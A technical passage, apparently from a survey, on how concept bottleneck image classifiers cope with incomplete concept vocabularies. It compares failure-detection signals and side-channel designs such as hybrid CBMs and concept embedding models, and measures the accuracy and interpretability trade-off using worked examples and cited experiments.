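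A useful per-input test must therefore estimate both how much uncertainty the concepts leave and how much of it the image could resolve. Most available signals measure only one of these, and some measure neither.

### Label uncertainty given the concepts

A developer can count the labels for each combination of values, as above, if there are only a few yes-or-no concepts. With more concepts, the developer can use the label predictor's probabilities instead. *Measuring What Matters* uses them to let a model abstain whenever the probability of a label lies between a threshold τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, the reptile model would answer for groups A and B and abstain on group C.

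These probabilities also reflect uncertainty about the concept values. The same work includes a task in which a model checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for the validity of each row, column and block. The board is valid when all 27 hold, so the vocabulary is complete. But if the detectors give each concept a probability of 98%, and their errors are independent, the probability that all 27 hold is 0.98²⁷, or 58%. The label is then very uncertain although no concept is missing. A person would have to check most of the concepts to resolve this uncertainty. Confirming three raises the probability to only 62%, and reaching 90% takes 22.

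A developer can separate the two causes by rounding the concept scores to yes or no, as in the self-answer test. If the label becomes nearly certain, the doubt was about the concept values. If it stays near 50%, as in group C, the doubt is about what those values imply.

Leakage can hide the fact that the concepts do not suffice for an input. If the concept scores carry information beyond the concepts, as they did when Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept, the label predictor can be confident even when the concepts themselves leave the label very uncertain.

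### Disagreement with a black-box model

One can also run a concepts-only model and a black box on the same input and compare their answers. With two classes, one of them must be right whenever they differ. In group C they differ on between 74 and 106 animals, depending on how their errors overlap, and the black box is right in about 85% or more of those cases. In group A, where the two models are equally accurate, they differ on at most 20 animals, and each is right in exactly half of those cases. A disagreement is therefore a reason to prefer the black box only if it has done better than the concepts-only model on earlier inputs with similar concept values.

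*AnyBottle* searches for missing concepts using the inputs on which a concept model disagrees most with a black box. A misdetected concept can cause the same disagreement, however, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a concept is missing. It also fails to reveal a gap when both models make the same mistake, for instance because both rely on the background of a photograph.

*Legible Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for language models' errors in linking items within a prompt. It compares the model's answer with that of a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Across eight models, a score based on the disagreement between the two separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 81% to 95%, while the probe's own confidence was a poor signal. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still picked the right one of four options 47% to 80%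 of the time.

### Unusual inputs and unusual combinations

A deer has long legs and a short tail, a combination that none of the 1,000 animals has. The label predictor was not trained on this combination, and a simple check against the list of known combinations would flag it.

With many concepts, exact matching raises far too many alarms. The detectors that Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained for the 112 bird concepts in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* agreed with the recorded values 95.7% of the time. That still leaves about five wrong values per photograph, so few photographs would match any species exactly. It makes more sense to compare the concept values with the usual profile of the predicted class. *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors* (2022) describes a horse that a classifier labelled as a collie, although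 its concept values clearly differed from the usual collie profile.

*Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) ranks concepts by how strongly an image activates them and uses the ranking to judge whether the classifier has failed. It reports a false positive rate 3.7% lower on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 9% lower on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

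Tests for unusual inputs, or out-of-distribution tests, often don't measure failure. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticises evaluations that reward a method for separating outliers from ordinary inputs, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. In the reptile example, the deer may be easy to classify without a new concept once the training data include a few deer. But the hedgehogs and tortoises of group C share a combination with a fifth of all the animals, so a test for unusual combinations would not flag any of them.

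### Doubts about the concept values themselves

A concept detector that gives a probability near 50% is unsure whether the concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that the detectors' uncertainty rose when they added noise to bird photographs. Their model, MixCEM, represents each concept by a list of numbers with a fixed part, which is the same for every input, and a residual part, which can carry unnamed features of the particular input. The model combines them as

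fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × residual part

where p is the detector's probability for the concept and H(p) its uncertainty in bits. At p = 0.5 the factor is zero and the residual disappears. At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.92.

The model thus uses fewer unnamed features when its detectors are unsure, which is the opposite of what a fallback would do. The reasoning is that such inputs are probably unlike the training data, and unnamed features may be just as unreliable on them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report better accuracy than competing models on both ordinary and shifted inputs. But the gate doesn't test whether the concepts suffice. When legs and tails are clear, it would leave the residual almost at full strength both in group A, where the residual gains nothing, and in group C, where it is needed.

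A single detector can also be wrong with high confidence. To catch this, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train five detectors separately and compare their outputs. The uncertainty of the average probability has two parts. One is the average uncertainty of the individual detectors, which is high when the image is ambiguous to each of them. The other is the disagreement between detectors, which the researchers call epistemic uncertainty.

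The paper's example is a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird. All five detectors were nearly certain about its black plumage, but for "grey legs" they gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average probability, 0.52, has an uncertainty of almost 1 bit, while the uncertainty of the individual detectors averages 0.32 bits. The difference of 0.68 bits measures their disagreement (0.47 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms). The model wrongly identified the bird as a shiny cowbird, another dark species. Fixing "grey legs" at its average value removed a large part of the disagreement about the label.

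Across the test photographs, disagreement about the label had a rank correlation of about −0.46 to −0.48 with whether the answer was correct, so higher disagreement went with more errors. This is useful for finding misdetected concepts, but it isn't evidence that the method finds missing concepts, because the bird vocabulary is complete by construction.

The same researchers test whether concept scores keep their meaning when the label predictor changes. They train several CBMs separately and pair one model's detector with another's label predictor. On the birds, the swap lowered the average accuracy of jointly trained models from 70.7% to 70.2%. On a synthetic task with five classes of coloured shapes, the result depended on λ, the weight of the concept loss. At λ = 1, original and swapped pairs both had 100% accuracy. At λ = 0.01, each detector developed a code that worked only with its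 own label predictor. Original pairs still reached 99.6%, but swapped pairs fell to 20.5%, about the level of guessing, and the concept values matched the true ones only 51.6% of the time.

The swap test assesses whole models, not single inputs. Counting the label predictors whose outputs change for a given photograph would indicate unreliable scores rather than a gap in the vocabulary. Detectors that learn only from concept labels should pass the test even with an incomplete list, because the labels fix what each score means.

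### A learned selector: "Route, Interpret, Repeat"

A developer can train a model to decide which inputs the concepts can handle, instead of choosing a signal by hand. *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (Ghosh, Yu et al., 2023) splits the work of a trained black box among several interpretable models, called experts, and a "residual" network that covers the rest. Each expert predicts the label from the concepts and provides logical rules that explain the prediction. A selector, which also receives only the concepts, decides whether an input goes to the expert.

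In each round, the method trains a selector s and an expert e together. For input j, with image xⱼ and concept values cⱼ, the loss is

Lⱼ = ℓ(b(xⱼ), e(cⱼ)) × s(cⱼ) × qⱼ

where b is the current black box, s(cⱼ) is the probability that the selector sends the input to the expert, and qⱼ is the probability that the input got past the selectors of all earlier rounds. The function ℓ mainly measures how far the expert's class probabilities are from the black box's. It also includes a smaller term for the correct label and a penalty that favors rules with few concepts.

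The selector's coverage, ζ, is the average of s(cⱼ) over all m training inputs. The selective risk is the average loss divided by the coverage:

R = [(1/m) Σ Lⱼ] / ζ

With this risk alone, the selector could do very well by sending the expert only a few easy inputs. Ghosh and colleagues therefore require the coverage to reach at least a target τ, and enforce this with a penalty. The full training loss is

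½ [R + λₛ × max(0, τ − ζ)²] + ½ L_aux

The penalty is zero once coverage reaches the target. The last term, L_aux, trains the expert on all inputs, including those the selector does not assign to it, so that it learns something general before it specialises. Without that term, the expert could overfit to a badly chosen subset early in training.

In the reptile example, suppose that ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. An expert that takes every animal has a risk of 11.5%. With a target of τ = 0.8, the best choice is to send groups A and B to the expert, where the risk is 25 errors in 800, or 3.1%. If group C goes to the original black box, the combined system gets 959 of the 1,000 animals right, one fewer than the black box alone. With τ = 0.9, the selector has to give the animals in group C a probability of at least one half to meet the target. At test time, every input with a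 probability of one half or more goes to the expert, so all of group C would go there. A target that is too high therefore sends the expert inputs for which the concepts don't suffice.

After each round, Ghosh and colleagues retrain the last layers of the black box to reproduce what the expert missed on the inputs it didn't cover. The retrained network becomes the black box for the next round. They stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the inputs or when the accuracy of the final residual network falls below 70%.

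The percentages in the table are their accuracies, except for the chest x-ray task of detecting effusion (excess fluid), where they are AUCs. ResNet and ViT are types of image network. The CBM is trained sequentially.

| Task | Black box | CBM | Experts, on inputs they cover | Inputs covered | Experts and residual, on all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet | 88 | 65 | 86 | 90 | 84 |
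| Birds, ViT | 92 | 86 | 91 | 95 | 90 |
| Animals, ResNet | 89 | 88 | 87 | 91 | 86 |
| Animals, ViT | 99 | 94 | 97 | 94 | 94 |
| Effusion | 91 | 79 | 87 | 98 | 86 |

The method comes within five points of the black box on every task. It clearly beats the CBM on birds and x-rays but doesn't beat it on animals, which have 85 annotated concepts. On birds with ResNet, the gain is 19 points. The residual network handles only a tenth of the photographs, so it can account for at most ten of those points. At least nine must come from the experts, which learn from the black box and specialise in different kinds of input.

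The inputs left for the residual network are mostly hard, and the original black box classifies them poorly too. On the birds with ResNet, the figures imply that the residual network classifies roughly two thirds of its inputs correctly. These inputs resemble the silhouettes more than the hedgehogs, so a fallback helps little with them. Other hard inputs had wrong concept values. With ViT, correcting 20 concepts only for the birds that the last two experts handled raised the experts' accuracy from 91% to 96%. A learned selector of this kind identifies inputs that are hard for its experts, and a missing concept is only one possible reason for the difficulty.

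Later models make this choice gradual. MixCEM's gate adjusts the unnamed part separately for each concept, and AnyBottle can add concepts one at a time until the predicted class is probable enough. Both rely on a fixed rule, whereas Ghosh and colleagues train the selector to decide.

### Detecting and filling gaps after deployment

Whether a vocabulary is complete depends on the inputs as well as the task. In group A, 2% of the animals are reptiles. If many more of these reptiles appeared after deployment, legs and tails would separate the classes less well, but a label predictor fitted to the old mix of animals would still assign "mammal" a probability of 98%.

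Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, adapt a CBM to new inputs without needing their labels. Their method, CONDA, works with a foundation model, a large pre-trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers and stays unchanged throughout. Each concept is a direction in the space of these lists. The researchers distinguish three ways in which such a model can fail after deployment, and CONDA has a step for each:

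- The concept scores may shift, for instance because of blur. CONDA adjusts the concept directions so that the scores for each class again resemble those from training.
- The link between concepts and labels may change. CONDA retrains the label predictor.
- The vocabulary may lack something that the new inputs require. CONDA adds several new concept directions with their own label predictor, and adds its output to that of the main model.

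The third step rewards new directions for improving the predictions and for matching groups of similar images, and penalises them for overlapping with existing concepts or with one another. In place of the correct labels, which are unknown, CONDA uses the more confident prediction from two black-box predictors built on the same foundation model.

The most striking results are for Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds in which the test images change the usual pairing of birds and backgrounds. One CBM's accuracy fell from 97.8% on the original data to 32.0% on the test images, and CONDA raised it to 60.7%. The original vocabulary described backgrounds but had no concepts for birds. CONDA added five directions, and an automatic naming method labelled three of them "feathers", "wings" and "beak".

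Adaptation can also reduce accuracy. Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of CBM on five datasets. Average accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 cases and fell in the other three, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Those three were the only cases in which the unadapted CBM was already more accurate than both black-box predictors, as one would expect if the method learns from those predictors' outputs.

There is also little evidence that the new concepts produced the gains. When the backgrounds changed, retraining only the label predictor worked about as well as all three steps together, or better. For noise and blur, adjusting only the existing concept directions worked better than the full method. CONDA also processes the new images in batches and adds directions without first testing whether a concept is missing. It can therefore improve a vocabulary over time, but it can't identify which individual answers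 a user should distrust.

### When the concepts are right and the answer is wrong

The ten reptiles in group A are the hardest case. Their long legs and long tails are clearly visible, the detectors identify both concepts correctly, and the combination is the most common one in the dataset. The label predictor then incorrectly classifies them as mammals, with a probability of 98%.

No test that uses only the true concept values can find these ten animals, because the 490 mammals in the group have the same values as they do. This applies to the label uncertainty, the check for unusual combinations and the selector of Ghosh and colleagues. Better detectors wouldn't help, and neither would having a person confirm every concept.

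The table compares the main signals on this case and four others. It assumes that the label uncertainty comes from yes-or-no concept values.

| Input | High label uncertainty? | Black box disagrees? | Unusual combination? | Detectors unsure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedgehog in group C | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Silhouette of a hedgehog | Yes | Unreliable | No | No |
| Deer with long legs and a short tail | No data | Possibly | Yes | No |
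| Horse with its legs hidden by grass | No | Likely if "long legs" is wrong | No | Yes |
| Reptile in group A | No | Possibly | No | No |

For the reptile, only the black box might signal that the concepts do not suffice, because it uses the whole image. This signal is weak, since the black box is wrong in half of its disagreements with the concepts in group A.

Ordinary image classifiers have a similar problem with confident errors. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that the highest class probability, the usual measure of confidence, barely responds to some changes in the network's activations. Many activation-based tests don't help because they measure how well the classes are separated, which the class probability already reflects.

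Their own method takes the activations just before the final layer and removes the main directions in which they vary. In what remains, it measures the distance from the input to the nearest examples of the predicted class. It then converts this distance to a percentile and combines it with the class probability, using a single weight chosen on validation data. The classifier does not need to be retrained.

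A similar test might help a concept model. A reptile in group A may lie far from the mammals in directions that the concepts "long legs" and "long tail" don't capture, even though its concept values are ordinary. This distance shows that the input is atypical of its predicted class, but not which property is missing or whether the answer is wrong. If the network's activations contain no information about the scales, neither this test nor a black box built on the same activations can detect the problem, and the error can be found only when someone learns the correct label.

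## How can a model use unnamed features alongside named ones, and how much accuracy do they add?

The ten reptiles in group A have the same concept values as 490 mammals. A model can classify both kinds of animal correctly only if its label predictor receives other information about the photograph. The path that carries this information is called a side channel. Side channel designs vary, but Debot and Marra show that the existing ones all fit one formula.

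### The general formula

Write c for one combination of concept values and z for one possible output of the side channel. The probability of label y for input x is then

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z|x) × p(y|c,z)

where the sum runs over every combination of c and z. Each factor is one part of the model:

- p(c|x) is the concept detector. It gives the probability of each combination of concept values for this input.
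- p(z|x) is the side channel, which covers whatever else the model computes from the input and passes on. No annotation fixes what z means.
- p(y|c,z) is the label predictor. It receives the concepts and z, but not the input itself.

Most designs produce a single c and a single z for each input instead of spreading probability over several values of each. The sum then has one term, so the model runs the label predictor only once.

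An ordinary CBM is the special case where z doesn't depend on the input. At the opposite extreme, z encodes the label and the label predictor ignores the concepts. Debot and Marra note that a model with a side channel can typically learn any mapping from inputs to labels, whatever its concept vocabulary. How much the model uses the concepts depends on the form of z and on how the model is trained.

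| Design | What z is | What the label predictor does with z | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM | Extra numbers without labels | Takes them as further inputs | Everything together |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM (PCBM-h) | A contribution to the final score | Adds it to the score from the concepts | Concept part first, then z |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | Two lists of numbers per concept | Mixes each pair according to the concept's probability | Everything together |
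| Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR) | A choice from a list of rules | Applies the chosen rule to the concepts | Everything together |

### Extra units beside the concepts

The hybrid CBM adds m unlabeled units to the layer that holds the k concept values. Forest and colleagues write its answer as

ŷ = f(s(ĉ₁), …, s(ĉₖ), ĉₖ₊₁, …, ĉₖ₊ₘ)

where s squeezes each concept score into the range from 0 to 1. The extra units keep their raw values. The training loss is the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, as in a jointly trained CBM, but the concept loss covers only the first k units. The others learn only from the label loss.

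As Mahinpei and colleagues point out, a developer can't train the extra units in advance, because nobody has labels for the missing concepts. The only available guide is whether the final answer improves.

An unnamed feature can learn any information that improves the model's answer, even if that information isn't the missing concept. In the task with the random numbers x, y and z, Mahinpei and colleagues added a unit for the missing concept, the sign of z. The unit predicted that sign with an AUC of 40%, give or take 40 points across training runs.

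The average AUC probably understates what the unit learned. Nothing determines whether a high value of an unlabeled unit stands for "positive" or "negative", and an AUC of 0% is as informative as one of 100% because reversing the answers turns one into the other. If the 40 points are a standard deviation, most runs must have been well away from the uninformative 50%. The unit may therefore have encoded the sign of z in many runs.

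Even so, the extra unit did not cleanly separate the missing information from the rest. In some runs it also carried information about x and y, which already had their own units. The two named scores still predicted the sign of z with AUCs of 68% and 69%, only slightly lower than without the extra unit.

### A residual added after the concepts

A post-hoc CBM starts from a trained network. It computes concept scores from the network's activations and fits a linear label predictor to those scores. The predictor is sparse, meaning training pushes most of its weights to zero so that people can read the rest.

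*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) addresses the case in which the resulting model does worse than the original network because its concepts are not expressive enough. The remedy, PCBM-h, has two stages. The developer first fits the concept part and freezes it, and then trains a second linear predictor, the residual r, on the full activations. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) writes the second stage as

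minimise over r: average label loss of g(q(h(x))) + r(h(x))

where h(x) stands for the activations, q(h(x)) for the concept scores and g for the frozen label predictor. Only r changes during this stage, so it learns to supply what the concepts left out.

The reptile example shows what adding the two scores means. In group A the odds of a mammal are 490 to 10, so the concept part gives a score of ln(490/10), or 3.9. In group C it gives ln(90/110), or −0.2. A positive total means "mammal". For a hedgehog in group C, the residual has to exceed only 0.2 to correct the answer, but for a reptile in group A it has to fall below −3.9. Unnamed evidence thus changes the answer easily where the concepts leave it open and must be much stronger where they do not. (Nothing in the design stops r from being that strong.)

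Since the concept part was complete before r was added, a developer can drop r to measure how well the concepts predict alone. The 2022 work hypothesizes that r will recover the original accuracy. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* later tested PCBM-h, with a linear residual, on datasets where plain post-hoc CBMs had responded poorly to corrections, and average predictive performance improved only slightly.

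Adding a residual may improve accuracy only slightly even if the vocabulary is far from complete, because the concept scores may already carry much of the information that the named concepts leave out. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how to check for this by replacing the concept directions with random ones, freezing them, and training a decoder to rebuild the network's activations from the resulting scores. If the decoder succeeds, even random directions let most of the information through, which leaves little for a residual to add.

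### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, put the extra capacity inside the concepts themselves. For each concept i, their CEM computes two lists of numbers, or vectors, from the input. One, cᵢ⁺, represents the concept as present and the other, cᵢ⁻, represents it as absent. A scoring function that all concepts share estimates the probability pᵢ that the concept is present, and the model mixes the two vectors accordingly:

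ĉᵢ = pᵢ × cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) × cᵢ⁻

The label predictor then receives the mixed vectors of all the concepts. All the parts are trained jointly, but the concept loss depends only on the probabilities pᵢ, so only the label loss shapes the other information in the vectors.

Neither a hedgehog nor a tortoise has long legs or a long tail, so a CBM that passes on yes-or-no values gives the label predictor the same two zeros for both animals. A CEM passes on two "absent" vectors computed from each photograph, so they can differ between the animals. The vector for "no long legs" could end up containing information about scales, although nothing in the concept's name suggests this. The CEM in *Measuring What Matters* has considerable room for such information because it uses 16 numbers per concept. With a vocabulary of 12 concepts, the label predictor receives 192 numbers instead of 12.

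CEM training also includes random interventions, which replace the predicted probability with the annotated value for some concepts, typically a quarter of them, before the label is computed. This trains the label predictor to use correct values, and Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that corrections at test time then help more than they do in a standard CBM.

### A side channel that only picks a rule

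In the designs so far, unnamed numbers enter the calculation of the answer directly. The Concept Memory Reasoner, from *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), uses its side channel only to select a logic rule for each input from a fixed list learned during training. The model then evaluates that rule on the predicted concepts alone. People can read the whole list, and a program can verify whether the rules satisfy a desired property.

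Suppose that the list for the reptile task has two rules:

- Rule 1: it is a mammal if it has long legs.
- Rule 2: it is a mammal if it does not have a long tail.

For a certain tortoise, the detector gives "long legs" a probability of 0.1 and "long tail" a probability of 0.2. The selector gives rule 1 a probability of 0.9 and rule 2 a probability of 0.1. The general formula then yields

p(mammal|x) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17

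For a hedgehog with the same concept probabilities, the selector might assign rule 2 a probability of 0.9. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.73. The two animals get different answers from identical concept values, and each answer comes with a readable rule. But the difference comes from the choice of rule, which has no readable explanation.

The side channel can only choose among the rules in the list. Both rules classify every animal in group B as a reptile, so choosing between them cannot correct the errors on the 15 mammals there. That would require a third rule that classifies short-legged, long-tailed animals as mammals. With enough rules, the model can represent any yes-or-no classification of the inputs, however poor the vocabulary.

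Debot and Marra describe two related designs. In a Deep Concept Reasoner, the side channel produces a new rule for each input by giving every concept two numbers, one for whether the concept matters and one for whether it should be present or absent. In a CBM with additional unsupervised concepts, the side channel supplies unnamed units and the weights that the label predictor applies to all units, named and unnamed.

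*Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends rule selection to the concepts. Its model predicts only a few concepts directly and derives the others from them, using a separate list of rules for each. The choice of rule at every step depends partly on a list of unnamed numbers, so unnamed features can affect the concept values as well as the final label.

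### Joint and sequential training

A side channel should supply what the concepts lack, but it may also learn what they already express. Joint training does nothing to prevent this. Suppose that one concept c determines the label and that an unlabeled unit z happens to copy it. A linear label predictor computes

w₁c + w₂z + b = (w₁ + w₂)c + b

Every way of splitting the same total between w₁ and w₂ gives the same answers and the same label loss, so the label loss does not favor a model that relies entirely on the concept over one that ignores it.

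Sequential training breaks the tie between w₁ and w₂. If the developer fits w₁ first and freezes it at its best value, the best value for w₂ is zero, so an unnamed feature that only copies the concept gets no weight. PCBM-h is trained this way, which makes it safer in this respect than a hybrid CBM or a CEM.

Freezing the concept predictor doesn't completely prevent the residual from repeating concept information, because the residual receives all the activations, including those from which the model computes the concepts. Repeating this information improves accuracy whenever the frozen predictor hasn't made full use of it. For example, the sparsity penalty on the concept predictor can hold the weight w₁ below its best value, and the residual can then make up the difference. The residual can also correct the concept detector's mistakes or, if the activations allow it, help a linear predictor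 with a task such as XOR. In all these cases, the residual improves accuracy without adding a missing concept.

Debot and Marra found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on side channels they didn't need. The task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits themselves, which fully determine the sum. Models with a neural label predictor could have computed the sum from these concepts, but they also used their side channels heavily.

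### How much accuracy the side channel adds

Marcou and colleagues trained a CEM and a CBM with yes-or-no concepts on the complete and shortened vocabularies for birds and animals. The table shows label accuracy before any correction, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Concepts | CBM | CEM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 69.6% | 70.5% | 0.9 |
| CUB-Incomplete | 22 | 47.9% | 64.8% | 16.9 |
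| AwA2 | 85 | 92.3% | 92.6% | 0.3 |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 9 | 68.2% | 91.9% | 23.7 |

With the full vocabularies, the gains are about as small as the variation between training runs. With the short ones, the CEM closes nearly all of the accuracy gap between the CBM and the black box. It matches the black box on the birds and comes within 0.6 points on the animals.

The AwA2-Incomplete result is the clearest evidence that a side channel can supply missing information. The CEM's accuracy is 15.7 points above the 76.2% ceiling for the nine concepts, and the concept values cannot account for that excess. The other 8 points of its gain might come from making up for the detectors' mistakes.

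The evidence from the birds is weaker. The CEM's accuracy is 20 points below the 84.9% that the true values of the 22 concepts allow, so its gain could come from more detailed evidence about the listed concepts, such as how clearly a wing pattern shows, rather than from properties outside the vocabulary. The CEM's detectors are hardly better than the CBM's (average AUC 97.1% against 97.0%), so the extra information must be in the vectors. The accuracy figures aren't enough to identify that information.

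Marcou and colleagues also tested a stochastic CBM, which learns how the concepts vary together but has no side channel. It reached 49.0% accuracy on CUB-Incomplete and 68.4% on AwA2-Incomplete, about the same as the plain CBM. Learning these relationships did not make up for the information missing from the listed concepts. A model that added 20 unnamed yes-or-no units to the named concepts reached 68.2% and 91.8%.

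These gains would probably be smaller against a standard CBM, because its concept scores can leak some of the same information. Part of what a CEM adds to a yes-or-no CBM is therefore information that many existing models already use implicitly.

*Measuring What Matters* compares a CBM and a CEM on its robot dataset, using five concept vocabularies and ten training runs for each. Before corrections, the CBM's accuracy ranged from 71.9%, with concepts labeled by an image-text model, to 84.5%, with the complete vocabulary. The CEM's accuracy ranged only from 83.8% to 85.8%, and it was no better than the CBM's when the vocabulary was complete. A side channel thus makes accuracy almost independent of the vocabulary, so a CEM's accuracy is very weak evidence of the quality of its concepts.

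Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero describe CEMs as more accurate than, or competitive with, networks without concepts. On the robots, the CEM's accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points below the black box's 88%, whichever vocabulary it had.

### A gap that appears only after training

The robot experiment also shows where this kind of compensation fails. Each robot belongs to one of two fictional types, depending on whether its score is above or below 16.5, with a little randomness near that value. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points, pointy feet add 8, knees subtract 3, and elbows subtract 2. A model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

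Five of the ten foot shapes are pointy and five are flat. The 3,800 training robots have only the six shapes that the incomplete vocabulary covers, while the 10,000 test robots have all ten in equal proportion. For a robot with one of the other four shapes, all six foot concepts are false, so the concept values don't indicate whether the feet are pointy.

*Measuring What Matters* compares the CBM and the CEM with two other designs that let image information past the concepts. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution over lists of numbers. ECBM encodes the image once and uses that encoding to detect the concepts. It also uses the encoding to predict the label until someone corrects a concept. The last column gives accuracy after the researchers corrected all the concepts of every robot whose answer was reasonably likely to change.

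| Model | Complete vocabulary, no corrections | Incomplete vocabulary, no corrections | Incomplete vocabulary, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the incomplete vocabulary, all four models stay below the black box's 88%, even after the corrections. The CBM cannot represent the missing shapes. The other three could in principle have done better, and the researchers traced each failure to a different cause.

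The CEM encoded the missing information but barely used it. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the vectors for the six foot concepts whether a robot's feet were pointy. When they trained and tested the probe on robots with unfamiliar feet, it was right at least 99% of the time. When they trained it on familiar feet instead, its accuracy on unfamiliar ones ranged from 30% to 90% across four CEMs. Half of the unfamiliar shapes are pointy, so guessing would yield 50%. In the worst case, the pattern that indicated pointy feet among familiar shapes more or less indicated the opposite among unfamiliar ones.

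Like the second probe, the label predictor had learned only from familiar feet. In the CEM whose code carried over best, the difference in score between pointy and flat feet was 11.3 for familiar shapes and 7.7 for unfamiliar ones. This model classified 83% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly. In the other three, the difference for unfamiliar shapes shrank to between 0.1 and 1.6, and they classified 71% to 74% of these robots correctly. All four were right about 90% of the time on robots with familiar feet.

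In AwA2-Incomplete, the animals in the training photographs differed in the properties that the nine concepts omit, so the CEM could reduce its label loss by encoding those properties usefully. The robots' six foot concepts, by contrast, covered every foot in the training images, so learning a general notion of pointy feet would have done little to reduce the label predictor's loss. The experiment in *Measuring What Matters* supports the claim that a side channel can't be relied on to fill a gap that the training data did not contain. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that no architecture can make up for a missing concept.

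Correcting up to three concepts lowered ProbCBM's accuracy from 86.1% to 83.3%, and correcting all of them only brought it back to where it started. When someone corrects a concept, ProbCBM replaces the numbers it computed from the image with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". Training fits these two vectors to the concept detector, so if the detector can't recognise a concept, as with the robots' knees, the vectors end up nearly identical. The correction then replaces image information with almost nothing.

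ECBM was the only one of the three to do worse than the CBM, even though it should have been the least affected by gaps in the vocabulary, because it predicts the label from the image until someone makes a correction. Learning the concepts damaged its shared encoding. When the researchers retrained it on four of the runs without the concept terms in its loss, so that the encoding served only to predict the label, accuracy rose by 8 points on average. It rose more on robots with unfamiliar feet (from 66% to 77%) than on the others (from 80% to 86%).

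With the complete vocabulary, the same corrections made all four designs more accurate than the black box, with accuracies ranging from 89.2% for the CEM to 92.0% for the CBM. The plain CBM, which has no side channel, gained the most from having the right concepts.

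## How much interpretability is lost, and how is the loss measured?

On AwA2-Incomplete, the CEM was far more accurate than its nine named concepts allow, so some of its answers must depend on unnamed information. Counting those answers is one way to measure the loss of interpretability. The count is incomplete, because a model can use only named concepts and still combine them in a way that nobody can follow.

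### Two kinds of interpretability

Debot and Marra therefore distinguish two properties. A prediction has representation interpretability if it depends only on information that people can understand, which in these models means the concepts. A model has functional interpretability if people can understand the function that turns its concepts and unnamed features into an answer. Linear formulas, logic rules and small decision trees usually meet this standard and neural networks do not, although this depends on the reader.

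Debot and Marra give two opposite examples. In the first, a linear label predictor receives the concepts and a single unnamed unit that already encodes the label, and it puts all its weight on that unit. People can read the formula but can't tell what in the image determines the unit's value. In the second, the unnamed unit always has the same value, and a neural network predicts the label from the concepts. The prediction depends only on named concepts, but people can't tell how the network combines them.

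The table shows how the designs described so far differ in whether people can read the label predictor and in what the model can learn to compute from its concepts when the side channel carries no information about the input.

| Model | Readable label predictor? | What it can compute from concepts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid CBM with a neural label predictor | No | Any function |
| CEM | No | Any function |
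| Hybrid CBM with a linear label predictor | Yes | Linear functions |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Yes | Linear functions |
| CMR | Yes | Depends on the number of rules |

Models with readable label predictors are more limited. As in the XOR example, a limited label predictor may need unnamed features even when the concepts are sufficient, so increasing functional interpretability can reduce representation interpretability.

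### Switching the side channel off

To measure how much a model relies on its side channel, Debot and Marra run it in two modes. The default mode is the general formula from the previous section. In the bottleneck mode, the side channel's output no longer depends on the input:

p(ȳ|x) = Σ p(c|x) × p(z) × p(y|c,z)

The only change is that p(z) replaces p(z|x). A simple way to get p(z) is to average p(z|x) over the training inputs. If the side channel produces a list of numbers, Debot and Marra use the average list for every input.

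The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label with its fallback on and off. Suppose that in the reptile example, the two concepts classify the animals in groups A and B, and a black-box fallback classifies the 200 animals in group C. With the fallback off, the concepts classify all 200 as reptiles. If the black box classifies 90 of them as mammals, switching it off changes 90 of the 1,000 predictions, so the SIS is 91%. The fallback classifies 20% of the animals, but the concepts alone would give the same label for 110 of those 200.

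The gain in accuracy is smaller than the number of changed answers. The black box is right about 184 animals in group C, which is consistent with 82 of the 90 animals it labels as mammals being mammals. If so, it corrects 82 mistakes and makes 8 new ones, for a net gain of 74 correct answers.

Accuracy can't change unless answers change, so a side channel that raises a model's accuracy by some number of percentage points must lower its SIS by at least as many. On AwA2-Incomplete, the CEM reached 91.9% accuracy, while the nine concepts alone allow at most 76.2%. Any model that matches the CEM's accuracy but can't exceed 76.2% with its side channel off must therefore have an SIS of at most 84.3%. No training method can avoid this part of the loss, because it comes from the vocabulary.

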